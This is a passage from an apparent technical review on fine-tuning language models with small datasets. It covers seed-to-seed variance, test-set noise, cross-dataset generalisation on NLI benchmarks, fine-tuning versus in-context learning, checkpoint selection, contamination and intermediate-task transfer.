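Models can differ in this way and still score equally on MNLI, because few of its examples test the difference. Suppose one model relies on word overlap and another works out who did what to whom. They disagree only on pairs where the words overlap but the hypothesis doesn't follow. If such pairs made up 1% of MNLI, the models' scores could differ by at most one point there, but by up to 100 points on swapped sentences. The training set would contain equally few of these pairs, so training would hardly favour one rule over the other. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different sets of weights fit MNLI about equally well and that each run reaches one of them by chance. None of the 100 runs fully learned the second rule, though, since even the best got only 66% of the swapped sentences right.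 The mean on swapped sentences is far below what guessing would give, so most of the models relied on overlap to some degree.

MNLI has about 400,000 examples, so the experiment shows that behaviour on unseen data can vary between runs even when the target set is large, if few of its examples are informative. A small sample of MNLI would contain even fewer informative examples, so the variation seems unlikely to shrink, but McCoy and colleagues did not vary the size of the dataset.

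They also used the same pretrained weights in every run, and suspected that repeating pretraining would increase the scatter. Yang and Park compared the effects of the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds in their small models. They randomly chose 43 pretrained models and fine-tuned each with ten seeds. The pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in accuracy on unseen data, so repeating only the fine-tuning can miss most of the variation. Some models were much more sensitive to the fine-tuning seed than others. Across 14 fine-tuning seeds, one model's accuracy ranged from 9% to 31%, while one of the weakest stayed between 5% and 10%.

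### Failed runs on small datasets

On small datasets, some runs fail even on the target task. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*, call a run failed if its final score is no better than always giving the most frequent answer would achieve. They studied the larger version of BERT on tasks such as RTE (NLI, 2,491 training examples), MRPC (paraphrases, 3,669) and CoLA (grammaticality, 8,551). They dispute earlier work that blamed failed runs on forgetting or the small number of examples.

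To examine forgetting, Mosbach and colleagues compared three failed and three successful RTE runs on the model's original task, predicting hidden words in Wikipedia text. The failed models had lost far more of this ability, but restoring the original weights in about 10 of the 24 layers, starting from the top, was often enough to recover it. The failed models had also learned nothing new. Their training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss from giving each of the two possible answers a 50% chance. In the lower layers the gradients, which set how much each weight changes, had shrunk almost to zero, while the top layers kept changing. They conclude that these vanishing gradients caused the failure and that the forgetting resulted from it.

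To test the effect of dataset size, they drew 1,000 examples each from MRPC, CoLA and QNLI (a question-answering dataset with 104,744 examples) and fine-tuned with 25 seeds per dataset. With the usual three epochs, many runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, only one of the 75 runs failed, and scores varied almost as little as with full data. For QNLI, this meant more than 300 passes over the same 1,000 examples. Average scores stayed lower than with full data. A small dataset causes failures mainly by making training short, because three epochs of 1,000 examples last only 188 steps at their batch size of 16. A developer who always trains for three epochs will still see more failures with less data.

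Their remedy is to train for 20 epochs with bias correction, a part of the standard Adam training method that makes the first steps smaller. The table gives results over 25 seeds on held-out target data, as accuracy for RTE, F1 for MRPC and a correlation coefficient for CoLA, all multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Usual method, mean | Usual method, standard deviation | Remedy, mean | Remedy, standard deviation |
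|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

This makes results on target data more reliable, but there was no test on unseen data. All of McCoy and colleagues' runs did well on MNLI, but their scores on HANS still varied from run to run.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five random seeds on each of 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tasks. The standard deviation across seeds (labelled "variance" in the paper) ranged from 0.07 points on a large question-matching set to 18.2 on the SuperGLUE version of RTE, where the mean was 69.6%. The RTE spread probably comes from a couple of failed runs. Three runs at 84.5% and two at 47.3% would give these figures, and a model that always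 gives the rarer answer scores about 47% on RTE. Across tasks, the correlation between training-set size and standard deviation was only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 tasks.

Runs with similar accuracy can disagree on individual items in the target data too. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 2.8 points, but two runs disagreed on 21% of the items on average.

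### Larger models

Few researchers compare seeds on large models because each run is expensive, as *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) compared seeds on nine models, from BERT-base to Qwen3-14B (14 billion weights). They trained the models to detect invented answers to questions, using 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 examples. They ran each combination of model and training-set size 59 times, for 2,124 runs in all. The seed also determined which examples a run drew from a larger pool, so the spread in results partly reflects differences in the training data. All test data came from the same distribution as the training data.

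With 2,000 examples, most runs of RoBERTa-large scored about 97%, but 12 of the 59 fell below 70%. The mean was 88.4%, which almost no run scored. Of the 27 combinations with a mean of at least 70%, 15 fell below 70% in more than one run in ten. Mistral-7B, trained on 100 examples, fell below 70% in 21% of runs under one set of training settings and in 2% under another. The better set used longer training and a lower learning rate, as Mosbach and colleagues advise, but also a larger LoRA and a different prompt. Qwen3-14B never fell below 70% under either set.

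A few good runs are weak evidence of how often training fails. If one run in ten fails, five runs will all succeed 59% of the time. Choi and colleagues calculate that it takes 22 successes in a row to conclude, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 10%.

Results can still vary with the seed when the model and dataset are larger. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion weights on 59,107 Greek reasoning examples, using LoRA and three seeds. On 1,000 Greek questions in subjects that the training data also covered, the runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The lowest-scoring run left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting may explain part of the gap.

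This spread makes small improvements hard to establish. Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and Δ the true difference between two training methods. To have a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ]²

runs of each method. With Kirouane and Petrocheilos's σ of 4.4 points, that is 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for 3.2. Three runs also give only a rough value for σ, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The quadratic growth holds for any method of training. For reinforcement learning, *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives 16 seeds per method for a 5-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain, at a standard deviation of 5 points.

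Some results vary less with the seed. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50 to 5,000 examples of 30 tasks with three seeds. They summarised each task's accuracy across all sizes in one number, and the median change in that number between seeds was less than 0.02. However, a median over 30 tasks would not reveal failures on a few of them.

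Few studies of newer models compare seeds on behaviour outside the target data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) does, using five seeds per model and dataset. After fine-tuning on Dolly, an instruction dataset, a Llama model with about a billion weights had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds, though random sampling of the answers contributed to that range.

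### Noise from a limited number of test questions

A test set is itself a sample, so a score would change with other questions of the same kind. For a model with accuracy p on n independently drawn questions, the standard error is

√[p(1 − p) / n]

| Accuracy | Questions | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 2.8 points | 74% to 86% |
| 40% | 30 | 8.9 points | 22% to 58% |

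One of two equally good runs may score higher because it happens to do better on the questions in the test. This could explain a difference of one or two points, but a difference of 66 points between two runs on HANS is far too large, since even a test of 100 questions gives each score a standard error of at most 5 points.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separates this luck from real differences between models. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get question i wrong. If a mistake on one question said nothing about mistakes on others, the variance between runs on the test would be

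(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

Real differences between models add to this variance, because a better model tends to do better on many questions at once. Subtracting the expression from the observed variance therefore gives the variance in true accuracy, up to a small correction.

Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC 1,000 times each.

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated real standard deviation |
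|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

For BERT-base, picking the seed with the best validation score barely improves test performance. Runs in the top 15% on validation data beat the average run by only 0.09 points on the test set. For BERT-large, the model prone to failed runs, differences in validation score mostly reflect real differences in how well the runs generalise.

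The same method suggests that real differences between runs played a smaller role in the variation that remained after Mosbach and colleagues' remedy. For tasks with two answers, Jordan derives a noise variance of roughly the error rate divided by twice the number of held-out examples. This assumes that the share of runs giving an answer matches how often that answer is right. With RTE's 278 held-out examples and 32.7% error rate, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 2.4 points, compared with the 2.7 observed. Jordan checked the formula on image tasks, so it is only a rough guide here.

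Real differences between runs are larger on unfamiliar kinds of data, at least in image models. Jordan trained 1,000 classifiers on ImageNet photographs. The estimated standard deviation of real differences in their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ImageNet's own test distribution, but 0.257 on sketches of the same categories. McCoy and colleagues found a much stronger version of this pattern.

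Averaging over seeds does not remove the error from having few questions, because every run answers the same ones. Nor does averaging many generated answers to each question, a common practice on short mathematics tests such as the 30-problem AIME. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) divides the variance of the average score into two parts:

[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

Here x is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, σ² is the variance of a single answer to that question, and K is the number of answers per question. More answers per question reduce only the second part. The first part depends on which questions happen to be in the test, and only more questions reduce it.

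If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(x) is 1/12 and E(σ²) is 1/6. On 30 questions, the standard error is then 9.1 points with one answer per question, 6.5 with four, and 5.3 with infinitely many. With 64 answers per question, a researcher who treated all 1,920 answers as independent would report a standard error of 1.1 points instead of the correct 5.4. This understates the uncertainty because 64 answers to one question give little information about the model's chances on a different question.

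## Cross-dataset tests: what one unseen dataset shows and what several show

McCoy and colleagues could tell their hundred models apart only because they had HANS, which tests for one family of shortcuts. In a cross-dataset test, which is broader, a researcher fine-tunes a model on one dataset, then tests it on others that different people made for the same task from different material. If the model still scores well, it has probably learned something about the task and not just the habits of one group of annotators.

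A low score is harder to interpret, because datasets for nominally the same task can define correct answers differently. For example, PAWS labels sentence pairs by whether they are paraphrases. Researchers who use it as an NLI test have to count paraphrases as entailed and everything else as not entailed. But "a dog is asleep on the sofa" entails "a dog is asleep" without being a paraphrase of it, so a model that judges entailment perfectly could still lose points. Boglioni and colleagues removed all neutral examples from their NLI datasets because annotation policies differ between datasets, which left two possible answers and a chance level of 50%.

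### Effective robustness

Models that do better on target data usually do better on related unseen data too. A higher unseen score may therefore mean only that a model is better at the task in general. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, compare models at equal target scores instead. Of two models with the same target score, the one with the higher unseen score has the higher effective robustness. Since two models rarely have exactly the same target score, the researchers fine-tuned each on samples of many sizes and interpolated between the results. This gives a curve f that predicts the unseen score of a reference model from its target score, and for any other model

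effective robustness = unseen score − f(target score)

Suppose the curve f(T) = 0.6 × T + 15 predicts a model's score on unseen data from its score T on target data. Model A scores 80 on target data and 66 on unseen data. The curve predicts 63, so its effective robustness is +3. Model B scores 90 and 67. The curve predicts 69, so its effective robustness is −2. B is still the better choice for someone who needs a model for the unseen data, because it scores a point higher there. Effective robustness is for comparing methods, since it shows whether a method improves generalisation by more than its better target score would predict.

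Liu and colleagues tested whether models that need fewer target examples to reach a given score generalise better. Such models might do so because they have had less chance to pick up the quirks of those examples. The study tried three changes that reduce the number of examples needed, on 14 datasets for NLI, sentiment classification and question answering. The changes were prompt-based fine-tuning (in which the model answers by filling in a word), larger models and more pretraining text. The table shows how each change affected effective robustness, averaged over the unseen datasets.

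| Change | NLI | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | Better, up to about 1,000 examples | Better, up to about 130 examples | Not tested |
| Larger model | Little change | Better | Little change |
| More pretraining text | Better | Better | Little change |

Prompt-based fine-tuning, more pretraining text and larger models all reduced the number of target examples needed, but only some of these changes improved robustness on average, and results on individual datasets sometimes differed from the average. Prompt-based fine-tuning on MNLI did not improve robustness on SNLI. More pretraining text improved robustness on the biomedical questions in BioASQ, although it did not do so for question answering on average. Larger models were better at sentiment overall but less robust when fine-tuned on SST-2 and tested on IMDb. A larger model scored higher on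 SST-2's single sentences but was no better at handling IMDb's longer, paragraph-length texts, so its IMDb score fell further below the prediction.

A model that had seen no target examples was no more robust than the prompt-based models, so exposure to a small target set can't be the main reason for poor results on unseen data in these experiments.

### Seven unseen datasets for one task

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether a result on one unseen dataset predicts the result on another. They fine-tuned two families of open models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion weights) and the newer OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion), on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI. They used LoRA and kept each model's own output layer, with a prompt that gave the premise and the hypothesis and asked for yes or no. They then tested every model on the seven NLI datasets it had not been trained on. The table gives the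 accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

| Test set | Material | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (target) | Image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General entailment | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | Pairs that test word-overlap shortcuts | 58.8% | 66.7% |
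| ANLI | Pairs that people wrote to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | What a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | Similar wording, same or different meaning | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The two models are within two points of each other on the target data. OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail, but on PAWS it is 20 points behind and no better than guessing. A researcher who tested only on MNLI or RTE would conclude that the models generalise about equally well. A result from any one of these datasets could be a fair report of that experiment, but it would not safely support a general claim about how the models generalise.

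The same thing happens as the training set grows.

| Model and test set | 32 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B on SNLI (target) | 75.8% | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| OPT 30B on SciTail | 60.9% | 76.3% | 76.8% |
| OPT 30B on PAWS | 50.9% | 53.0% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2 32B on SNLI (target) | 67.7% | 92.7% | 98.0% |
| OLMo2 32B on SciTail | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.7% |
| OLMo2 32B on PAWS | 57.0% | 61.7% | 69.6% |

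With more SNLI examples, OPT improved on SciTail but not on PAWS, while OLMo2 improved on PAWS but not on SciTail. So neither dataset is simply harder than the other. Which one a model improves on depends on what it learned in its first training stage. Without scores from before fine-tuning, it is unclear how much of OLMo2's performance on PAWS came from that earlier stage.

### Correlating two unseen scores

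To study this more systematically, Boglioni and colleagues followed each model through its fine-tuning run. Comparing different models would have mixed in differences of size and pretraining, whereas the checkpoints of one run differ only in how far training has gone. But a plain correlation between two unseen scores would still mislead, since both tend to rise as the model gets better at the task. They therefore computed a partial correlation, which removes the part that the target score explains:

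1. At each checkpoint, measure the target score and the score on every unseen dataset.
2. For each unseen dataset, fit a curve that predicts its score from the target score.
3. Subtract the prediction from the actual score. The remainder, or residual, is positive when the checkpoint does better on that dataset than its target score suggests.
4. Compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the residuals for two unseen datasets.

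The residual is a form of effective robustness that uses earlier and later checkpoints of the same run as the reference. In an invented run with four checkpoints and two unseen datasets, X and Y, the fitted lines are 0.5 × target + 25 for X and 0.4 × target + 26 for Y.

| Target score | X score | X predicted | X residual | Y score | Y predicted | Y residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 49 | 50 | −1 |
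| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 55 | 54 | +1 |
| 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 59 | 58 | +1 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 61 | 62 | −1 |

The scores on X and Y both rise throughout the run, and their correlation is 0.85. But their partial correlation, controlling for the target score, is −1. Whenever the model does better on X than its target score predicts, it does worse than predicted on Y. A researcher who looked only at X would therefore favour the checkpoints that do worst on Y relative to their target score.

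In the real experiments, the partial correlations followed no general pattern. Two unseen datasets could have a strong positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations did not become stronger in larger models, and they were similar whether the researchers trained on SNLI or MNLI. Fitting straight lines gave almost the same results as fitting the more flexible curves that the study mainly used.

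Some of this disorder is probably noise. OPT stayed close to 50% on WNLI and PAWS, and when a model is guessing, its residuals reflect little more than a drift towards answering yes or no. Neighbouring checkpoints also resemble each other, so a run contains far fewer independent observations than checkpoints. A changed sign between two models is therefore weaker evidence than the accuracies in the tables above, where gaps of 16 to 22 points separate models with nearly the same target score. Both kinds of evidence support testing on several unseen datasets and reporting each one separately. An average would have hidden most of what happened here. Over the seven datasets, OPT averages 64% and OLMo2 averages 70%, even though OPT is far better on SciTail.

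### Fine-tuning compared with examples in the prompt

A developer with a few dozen examples can use in-context learning instead of fine-tuning. The examples go into the prompt and the weights don't change, so the model cannot overfit the examples or permanently forget anything. This makes in-context learning a useful baseline. If fine-tuning does worse on unseen data, changing the weights was probably a mistake.

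Early comparisons favoured in-context learning over fine-tuning, but one of them set GPT-3 against RoBERTa-large, a model about 500 times smaller. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) used the same models for both methods, seven versions of OPT with 125 million to 30 billion weights. Both methods received the same number of examples, 16 in the main comparison, and each test was repeated with ten different samples. The target data were MNLI or RTE, and the unseen data were the word-overlap part of HANS.

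| Model | RTE to HANS, fine-tuning minus in-context | MNLI to HANS, fine-tuning minus in-context |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | +12 points | +9 points |
| OPT 13B | +11 points | +8 points |
| OPT 30B | −2 points | 0 points |

Earlier comparisons favoured in-context learning because they tested it on a larger model than fine-tuning. With models of equal size, fine-tuning did better or about as well. The two methods hardly differed on smaller models, because both scored close to a model that always gives the same answer. The study also tested a paraphrase task, where only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat that baseline even on target data.

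HANS is only one unseen dataset, and OPT's pretraining data may have included parts of HANS or MNLI. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with invented languages. No model can have seen these languages before, and the researchers can control the distance between two of them. A small grammar generates strings of digits, and the model has to learn from up to 1,024 of them which strings are correct. The score is the chance that a random correct string has a lower loss than a random string with one error, so guessing gives 0.5.

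Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on new strings from the target language. All 18 models, from six families, eventually scored above 0.99 with fine-tuning. In-context learning scores varied widely, with family averages from 0.59 to 0.78 at up to 32 examples, and came close to fine-tuning in only a few models. Ghosh and colleagues also tested both methods on unseen languages, which they made by changing one to five of the grammar's rules. The first change replaced the sequence 1 2 3 with 1 3 2. The two methods performed about equally on these languages, and both did well only on the one with a single changed rule.

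The decline on the more distant languages may not be a failure to generalise. Nothing in the examples suggests that 1 3 2 is allowed, so a model that had learned the original grammar perfectly would treat it as an error. As in the two-symbol language, learning the target better can worsen results on unseen data. Still, the experiment shows that a large lead on target data can disappear after a modest change in the rules.

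In the same researchers' tests on MNLI, fine-tuning did better on unseen data as well. But their unseen examples came from other genres of MNLI, which contain nearly the same annotation artefacts, so the match with their result on the target language is unsurprising.

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) reach a different conclusion, that in-context learning can generalise more flexibly than fine-tuning when both use the same data. Their tests included reversals, in which a model learns a relation in one direction and has to use it in the other. Fine-tuning sometimes managed these too, when the reversed facts were part of a larger body of connected knowledge. There is no reason to expect one method to do best in all three studies, because they test different abilities: avoiding a shortcut, coping with changed rules,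 and drawing new conclusions from facts. Lampinen and Chaudhry also suggest combining the two methods by adding inferences the model draws in context to the fine-tuning data.

### Classification and generation

Almost every task so far has given the model a fixed set of answers to choose from. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared such classification tasks with tasks in which the model writes text. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000, 4,000 or 6,000 examples from one dataset and tested it on other datasets for the same task. The baseline was the untuned model, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

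| Task | Target data | Unseen data | Fine-tuned model against untuned model on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | SST-2, Yelp | About equal |
| Paraphrase | PAWS | QQP, STS-B | Better |
| NLI | MNLI | RTE, GPTNLI | Better |
| Summaries | XSum | PeerRead, CNN/DailyMail | Worse |
| Writing questions | SocialQA | TweetQA, SciQA | Worse |

Larger training sets did not generally close the gap on the writing tasks. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between classification and writing tasks to the range of possible answers. A new classification dataset has the same few labels as the old one, but a new summarisation dataset requires a different kind of summary.

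The scoring method may also explain part of it. For classification, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so a model could not fail by answering in the wrong form. They scored the written texts with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a text shares with a reference text, in the same order but with gaps allowed. XSum's summaries are one sentence long and CNN/DailyMail's are several, so a model that has learned to write one sentence will score badly on CNN/DailyMail even if it understands the articles as well as before. The learning rate was also 0.002, which is 40 times the top of the range that Szep and colleagues give for scarce data. A lower rate might do less damage.

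The problem was more severe when the researchers changed the task altogether. Models fine-tuned on classification scored almost zero at writing summaries or questions, because they mostly produced labels like those they had trained on. All the prompts had begun with the same symbols, which may have led the models to mistake one task for another. With a different prompt format, the model trained on Amazon reviews still failed to write questions but could summarise again, so at least some of the lost ability was still there.

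Yang and colleagues also found that putting one or two worked examples into each prompt during fine-tuning was a partial remedy. On PeerRead, a collection of scientific papers and their reviews, a model trained this way beat both ordinary fine-tuning and the untuned model. On SciQA it beat ordinary fine-tuning but not the untuned model. The method also changed the weights less than ordinary fine-tuning did, by about 20% on XSum and 7% on SocialQA. For classification, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on both target and unseen data. The researchers suspect that the models copied labels from the worked examples, which is an easy way to lower the loss without using the actual question.

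### Italian medical data

*Small LLMs for Medical NLP* aims to give hospitals a small model that they can run themselves. It fine-tuned models on about 5,500 Italian examples from several medical tasks and kept six datasets for testing only. Three test how well the model finds entities, such as diseases, in clinical text, and three contain multiple-choice questions from medical exams. On average over the six, the fine-tuned models gained 11.9 points (Llama), 6.1 (Qwen) and 3.9 (Gemma) over the untuned versions, which had help from worked examples and a constraint that forced valid output. Gemma's average gain is larger, 6.9 points, when calculated from the scores for the individual datasets. Gemma also had extra pretraining on medical text, so its gain is not due to fine-tuning alone.

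Averaging by type of task shows where the gains came from.

| Model | Finding entities, untuned | Finding entities, tuned | Exam questions, untuned | Exam questions, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.3 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 29.5 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 25.6 | 39.7 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.6 | 44.6 | 41.9 | 34.0 |

On unseen data, the only improvement was in finding entities. Accuracy on exam questions stayed flat in two models, which had started not far above guessing, and fell by 8 points in the third, which had started higher. On the datasets in its training mix, Llama had gained 45.5 points at finding entities and 23.6 on exam questions. About half of the gain in finding entities carried over to unseen data, but none of the gain on exam questions did.

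The gains in finding entities were also smaller on data that differed more from the training data. Averaged over the three models, the gain was 25 points on a dataset with the same definitions as one in training but different clinical notes. It was 23 points where the training data included the type of entity but defined it slightly differently, and 11 points for cognitive symptoms in psychiatric records, a type the training data did not include. A hospital that wanted to extract diseases could rely on this kind of model much more than one that wanted answers to clinical questions, and the overall average would not help either hospital decide.

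### Unseen data that the model has already seen

HANS and PAWS have been on the public web since 2019, so later models may have trained on them. If a model did, a high score may reflect memory, and a fall in its score after fine-tuning would mean that it had forgotten source data, not that it generalised worse to unseen data.

Boglioni and colleagues looked for such contamination with two methods. One checks whether the model assigns even the least probable words of a test example a higher probability than expected for new text. The other gives the model the beginning of an example and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. The results were inconclusive in most cases, though they suggest that the models had not memorised the test sets outright. OLMo2's pretraining data are public, so a search could in principle show whether they contain the test examples, but it would need an enormous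 index and the researchers did not manage it.

Indirect signs of contamination are even less reliable. Ghosh and colleagues suspected contamination because Qwen-2.5-7B was released six years after MNLI and, with either method, did much better on it than other models did. Qwen may have seen the test examples, or it may just be a better model.

The surest solution is to use test data that cannot have been in pretraining, either because a program generated them, as with the invented languages, or because people wrote them after the model's pretraining data were collected. Generated data are easy to control but far from ordinary use. Newly written data are expensive, and later models may have seen them in pretraining. An easier safeguard is to report the untuned model's score on the same test set. Memorised answers should raise the scores both before and after fine-tuning, so the difference between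 them is more trustworthy than either score alone. The protection is incomplete, because fine-tuning can teach a model the answer format, which helps it give answers it had already memorised.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A fine-tuning run produces many checkpoints, and Mosbach and colleagues compared three ways to choose which one to test. They took the checkpoint with the best score on the target dataset, the last checkpoint, or the one with the best score on HANS. Only the largest models did well on HANS when the checkpoint was chosen by target score, but smaller ones also did when it was chosen by HANS score. With a model of 2.7 billion weights, 7 of 10 runs on RTE produced a checkpoint that did at least as well on HANS as on RTE. The last checkpoint sometimes did well on HANS after training on RTE but usually did poorly after training on MNLI.

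The rule for choosing checkpoints affects their main conclusion. They write that fine-tuning outperforms in-context learning at 30 billion weights, but their main plots use checkpoints chosen by HANS score. With checkpoints chosen by target score, as in the earlier table, fine-tuning has no advantage at that size. The rule matters most for models whose scores on unseen data swing during training. Boglioni and colleagues, who always chose by target score, saw large swings in OPT but not in OLMo2.

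Once a researcher uses the unseen data to choose a checkpoint, the data become validation data, and the score on them overestimates performance on new data of the same kind. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measurement errors are independent, the highest score will be, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true accuracy. At 50% accuracy, that is 11 points with 50 test questions and 2.4 points with 1,000. Real checkpoints answer the same questions and make many of the same mistakes, so the actual excess is smaller. Even with more questions, the score would not show how well the method works on data that are really unseen, because a developer without examples of the data could not have found that checkpoint.

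A researcher can use a few unseen examples to choose a checkpoint and test it on the rest. Mosbach and colleagues found that 50 HANS examples were enough to identify the good checkpoints of OPT 13B; scores on the 50 had a correlation of 0.99 with scores on the full set. This worked because the scores varied so widely during training. The standard error with 50 examples is about 7 points, so the method would not reliably separate checkpoints that differ by 2 or 3 points.

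*Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) puts the target score first when choosing a checkpoint. Among the checkpoints within 0.2 percentage points of the best target score, it picks the one with the highest average on general questions from three standard test sets, or the earliest if there is a tie. These questions are separate from those in the reported results, so the reported questions did not influence the choice. But both groups of questions come from the same three test sets, so the reported general score still measures performance on the kind of data used to choose the checkpoint.

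A stricter procedure is to choose the checkpoint on one unseen dataset and report results on others. The partial correlations suggest that this will often give worse results, since a checkpoint that is unusually good on one unseen dataset may be unusually bad on another. Readers can judge how a selection rule affected the results only if the study reports the rule. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) goes further than most studies by releasing its validation subsets, its predictions and a record of the chosen checkpoints.

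## Experiments that change the first training stage

A developer who cannot collect more target data can still choose which model to fine-tune. Researchers measure how much that choice matters by keeping the small dataset fixed and varying the earlier training. Most of these experiments test the model on target data or on abilities it learned in the first stage, and very few include an unseen dataset.

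### Training on a large labelled task first

Around 2018, researchers began training models on a large labelled task, called the intermediate task, between pretraining and fine-tuning on the small target task. In *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding*, Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa-large on each of 11 intermediate tasks. They then fine-tuned a copy of each resulting model on each of 10 target tasks, running each of the 110 combinations three times. The table compares these models with ones that skipped the intermediate step, using scores on held-out target data.

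| Target task | Training examples | Score without intermediate task | Best change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (NLI) | 250 | 99.1 | −0.4 | −31.0 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 400 | 86.0 | +8.7 | −20.7 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 554 | 67.3 | +4.8 | −4.8 |
| RTE (NLI) | 2,490 | 83.5 | +5.1 | −18.2 |
| MultiRC (reading) | 5,100 | 47.4 | +10.1 | −10.6 |
| WiC (word senses) | 5,428 | 70.5 | +2.5 | −6.4 |
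| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 9,427 | 86.6 | +1.4 | −10.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9,741 | 74.0 | +0.4 | −12.0 |
| Cosmos QA (reading) | 25,588 | 81.9 | 0.0 | −9.1 |
| ReCoRD (news) | 100,730 | 86.0 | +0.2 | −12.4 |

Small target tasks gained most, apart from CB, which had almost no room to improve. The three largest gained practically nothing. Each task's gain is the best of 11 score changes, so it is partly luck, especially on COPA, where 100 test questions give a standard error of about 3.5 points, but the pattern of smaller tasks gaining more is clear across the ten tasks. A bad intermediate task lowered scores on target tasks of every size, and only 43 of the 110 combinations improved the score.

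The amount of intermediate data made no consistent difference. QQP, a set of 363,846 question pairs, lowered the average target score by 7.1 points, while Cosmos QA, with 25,588 examples, raised it by 2.6. The most useful intermediate tasks were Cosmos QA, HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and CommonsenseQA. Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded that tasks requiring complex inference work best. They also suspected that the harmful tasks had made the model forget part of its pretraining. Models with low target scores also did badly at detecting altered sentences, a task that resembles RoBERTa's original training.

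### Transferred skill or an easier start

If reasoning skills carry over from HellaSwag to the target task, a version of HellaSwag that needs no reasoning should help less. Chang and Lu (2021) made two such versions in *Rethinking Why Intermediate-Task Fine-Tuning Works*. HellaSwag gives four possible endings for each text, three of them written by a language model. For the first version, they removed the text, so the model could only choose by picking out the ending that a machine had not written. For the second, they cut Wikipedia sentences in half and had GPT-2, an older language model, write three false endings for each.

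They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large 36 times for each pair of tasks, with different seeds and training settings. Both artificial tasks helped about as much as HellaSwag on held-out target data, even when the target was medical NLI or questions about social situations. They also varied the size of the first artificial task for three target tasks, and 2,000 examples were enough for a noticeable improvement. Real HellaSwag may not have taught much reasoning either, since a model trained on it scored 65.0% without the texts, compared with 84.8% with them and 25% for guessing.

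Chang and Lu suggest that the intermediate step makes the target task easier to start learning. RoBERTa's pretraining only involves filling in hidden words, so the model has never had to combine the meaning of a whole text in the one position that a classifier reads. Almost any task about whole texts might teach it to do so. The smallest version of WinoGrande, a pronoun task, has 160 training examples. The model learned it after an intermediate task, but without one the training loss hardly changed. On versions with about 2,500 and 10,000 examples, the intermediate task improved the best run by less, but it still improved the average because fewer runs failed.

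Fewer failed runs explain only part of the improvement. They raise the average of 36 runs a good deal but the best run only slightly. That is roughly what happened when the intermediate task was judging grammar and the target was WiC, where the average rose by 3.9 points and the best run fell by 0.3. When HellaSwag was the intermediate task, the best run also improved, from 85.6% to 88.4% on RTE and from 71.8% to 73.7% on WiC. The intermediate task must also suit the target to some degree, since grammar training lowered the best WinoGrande result by 3.8 points.

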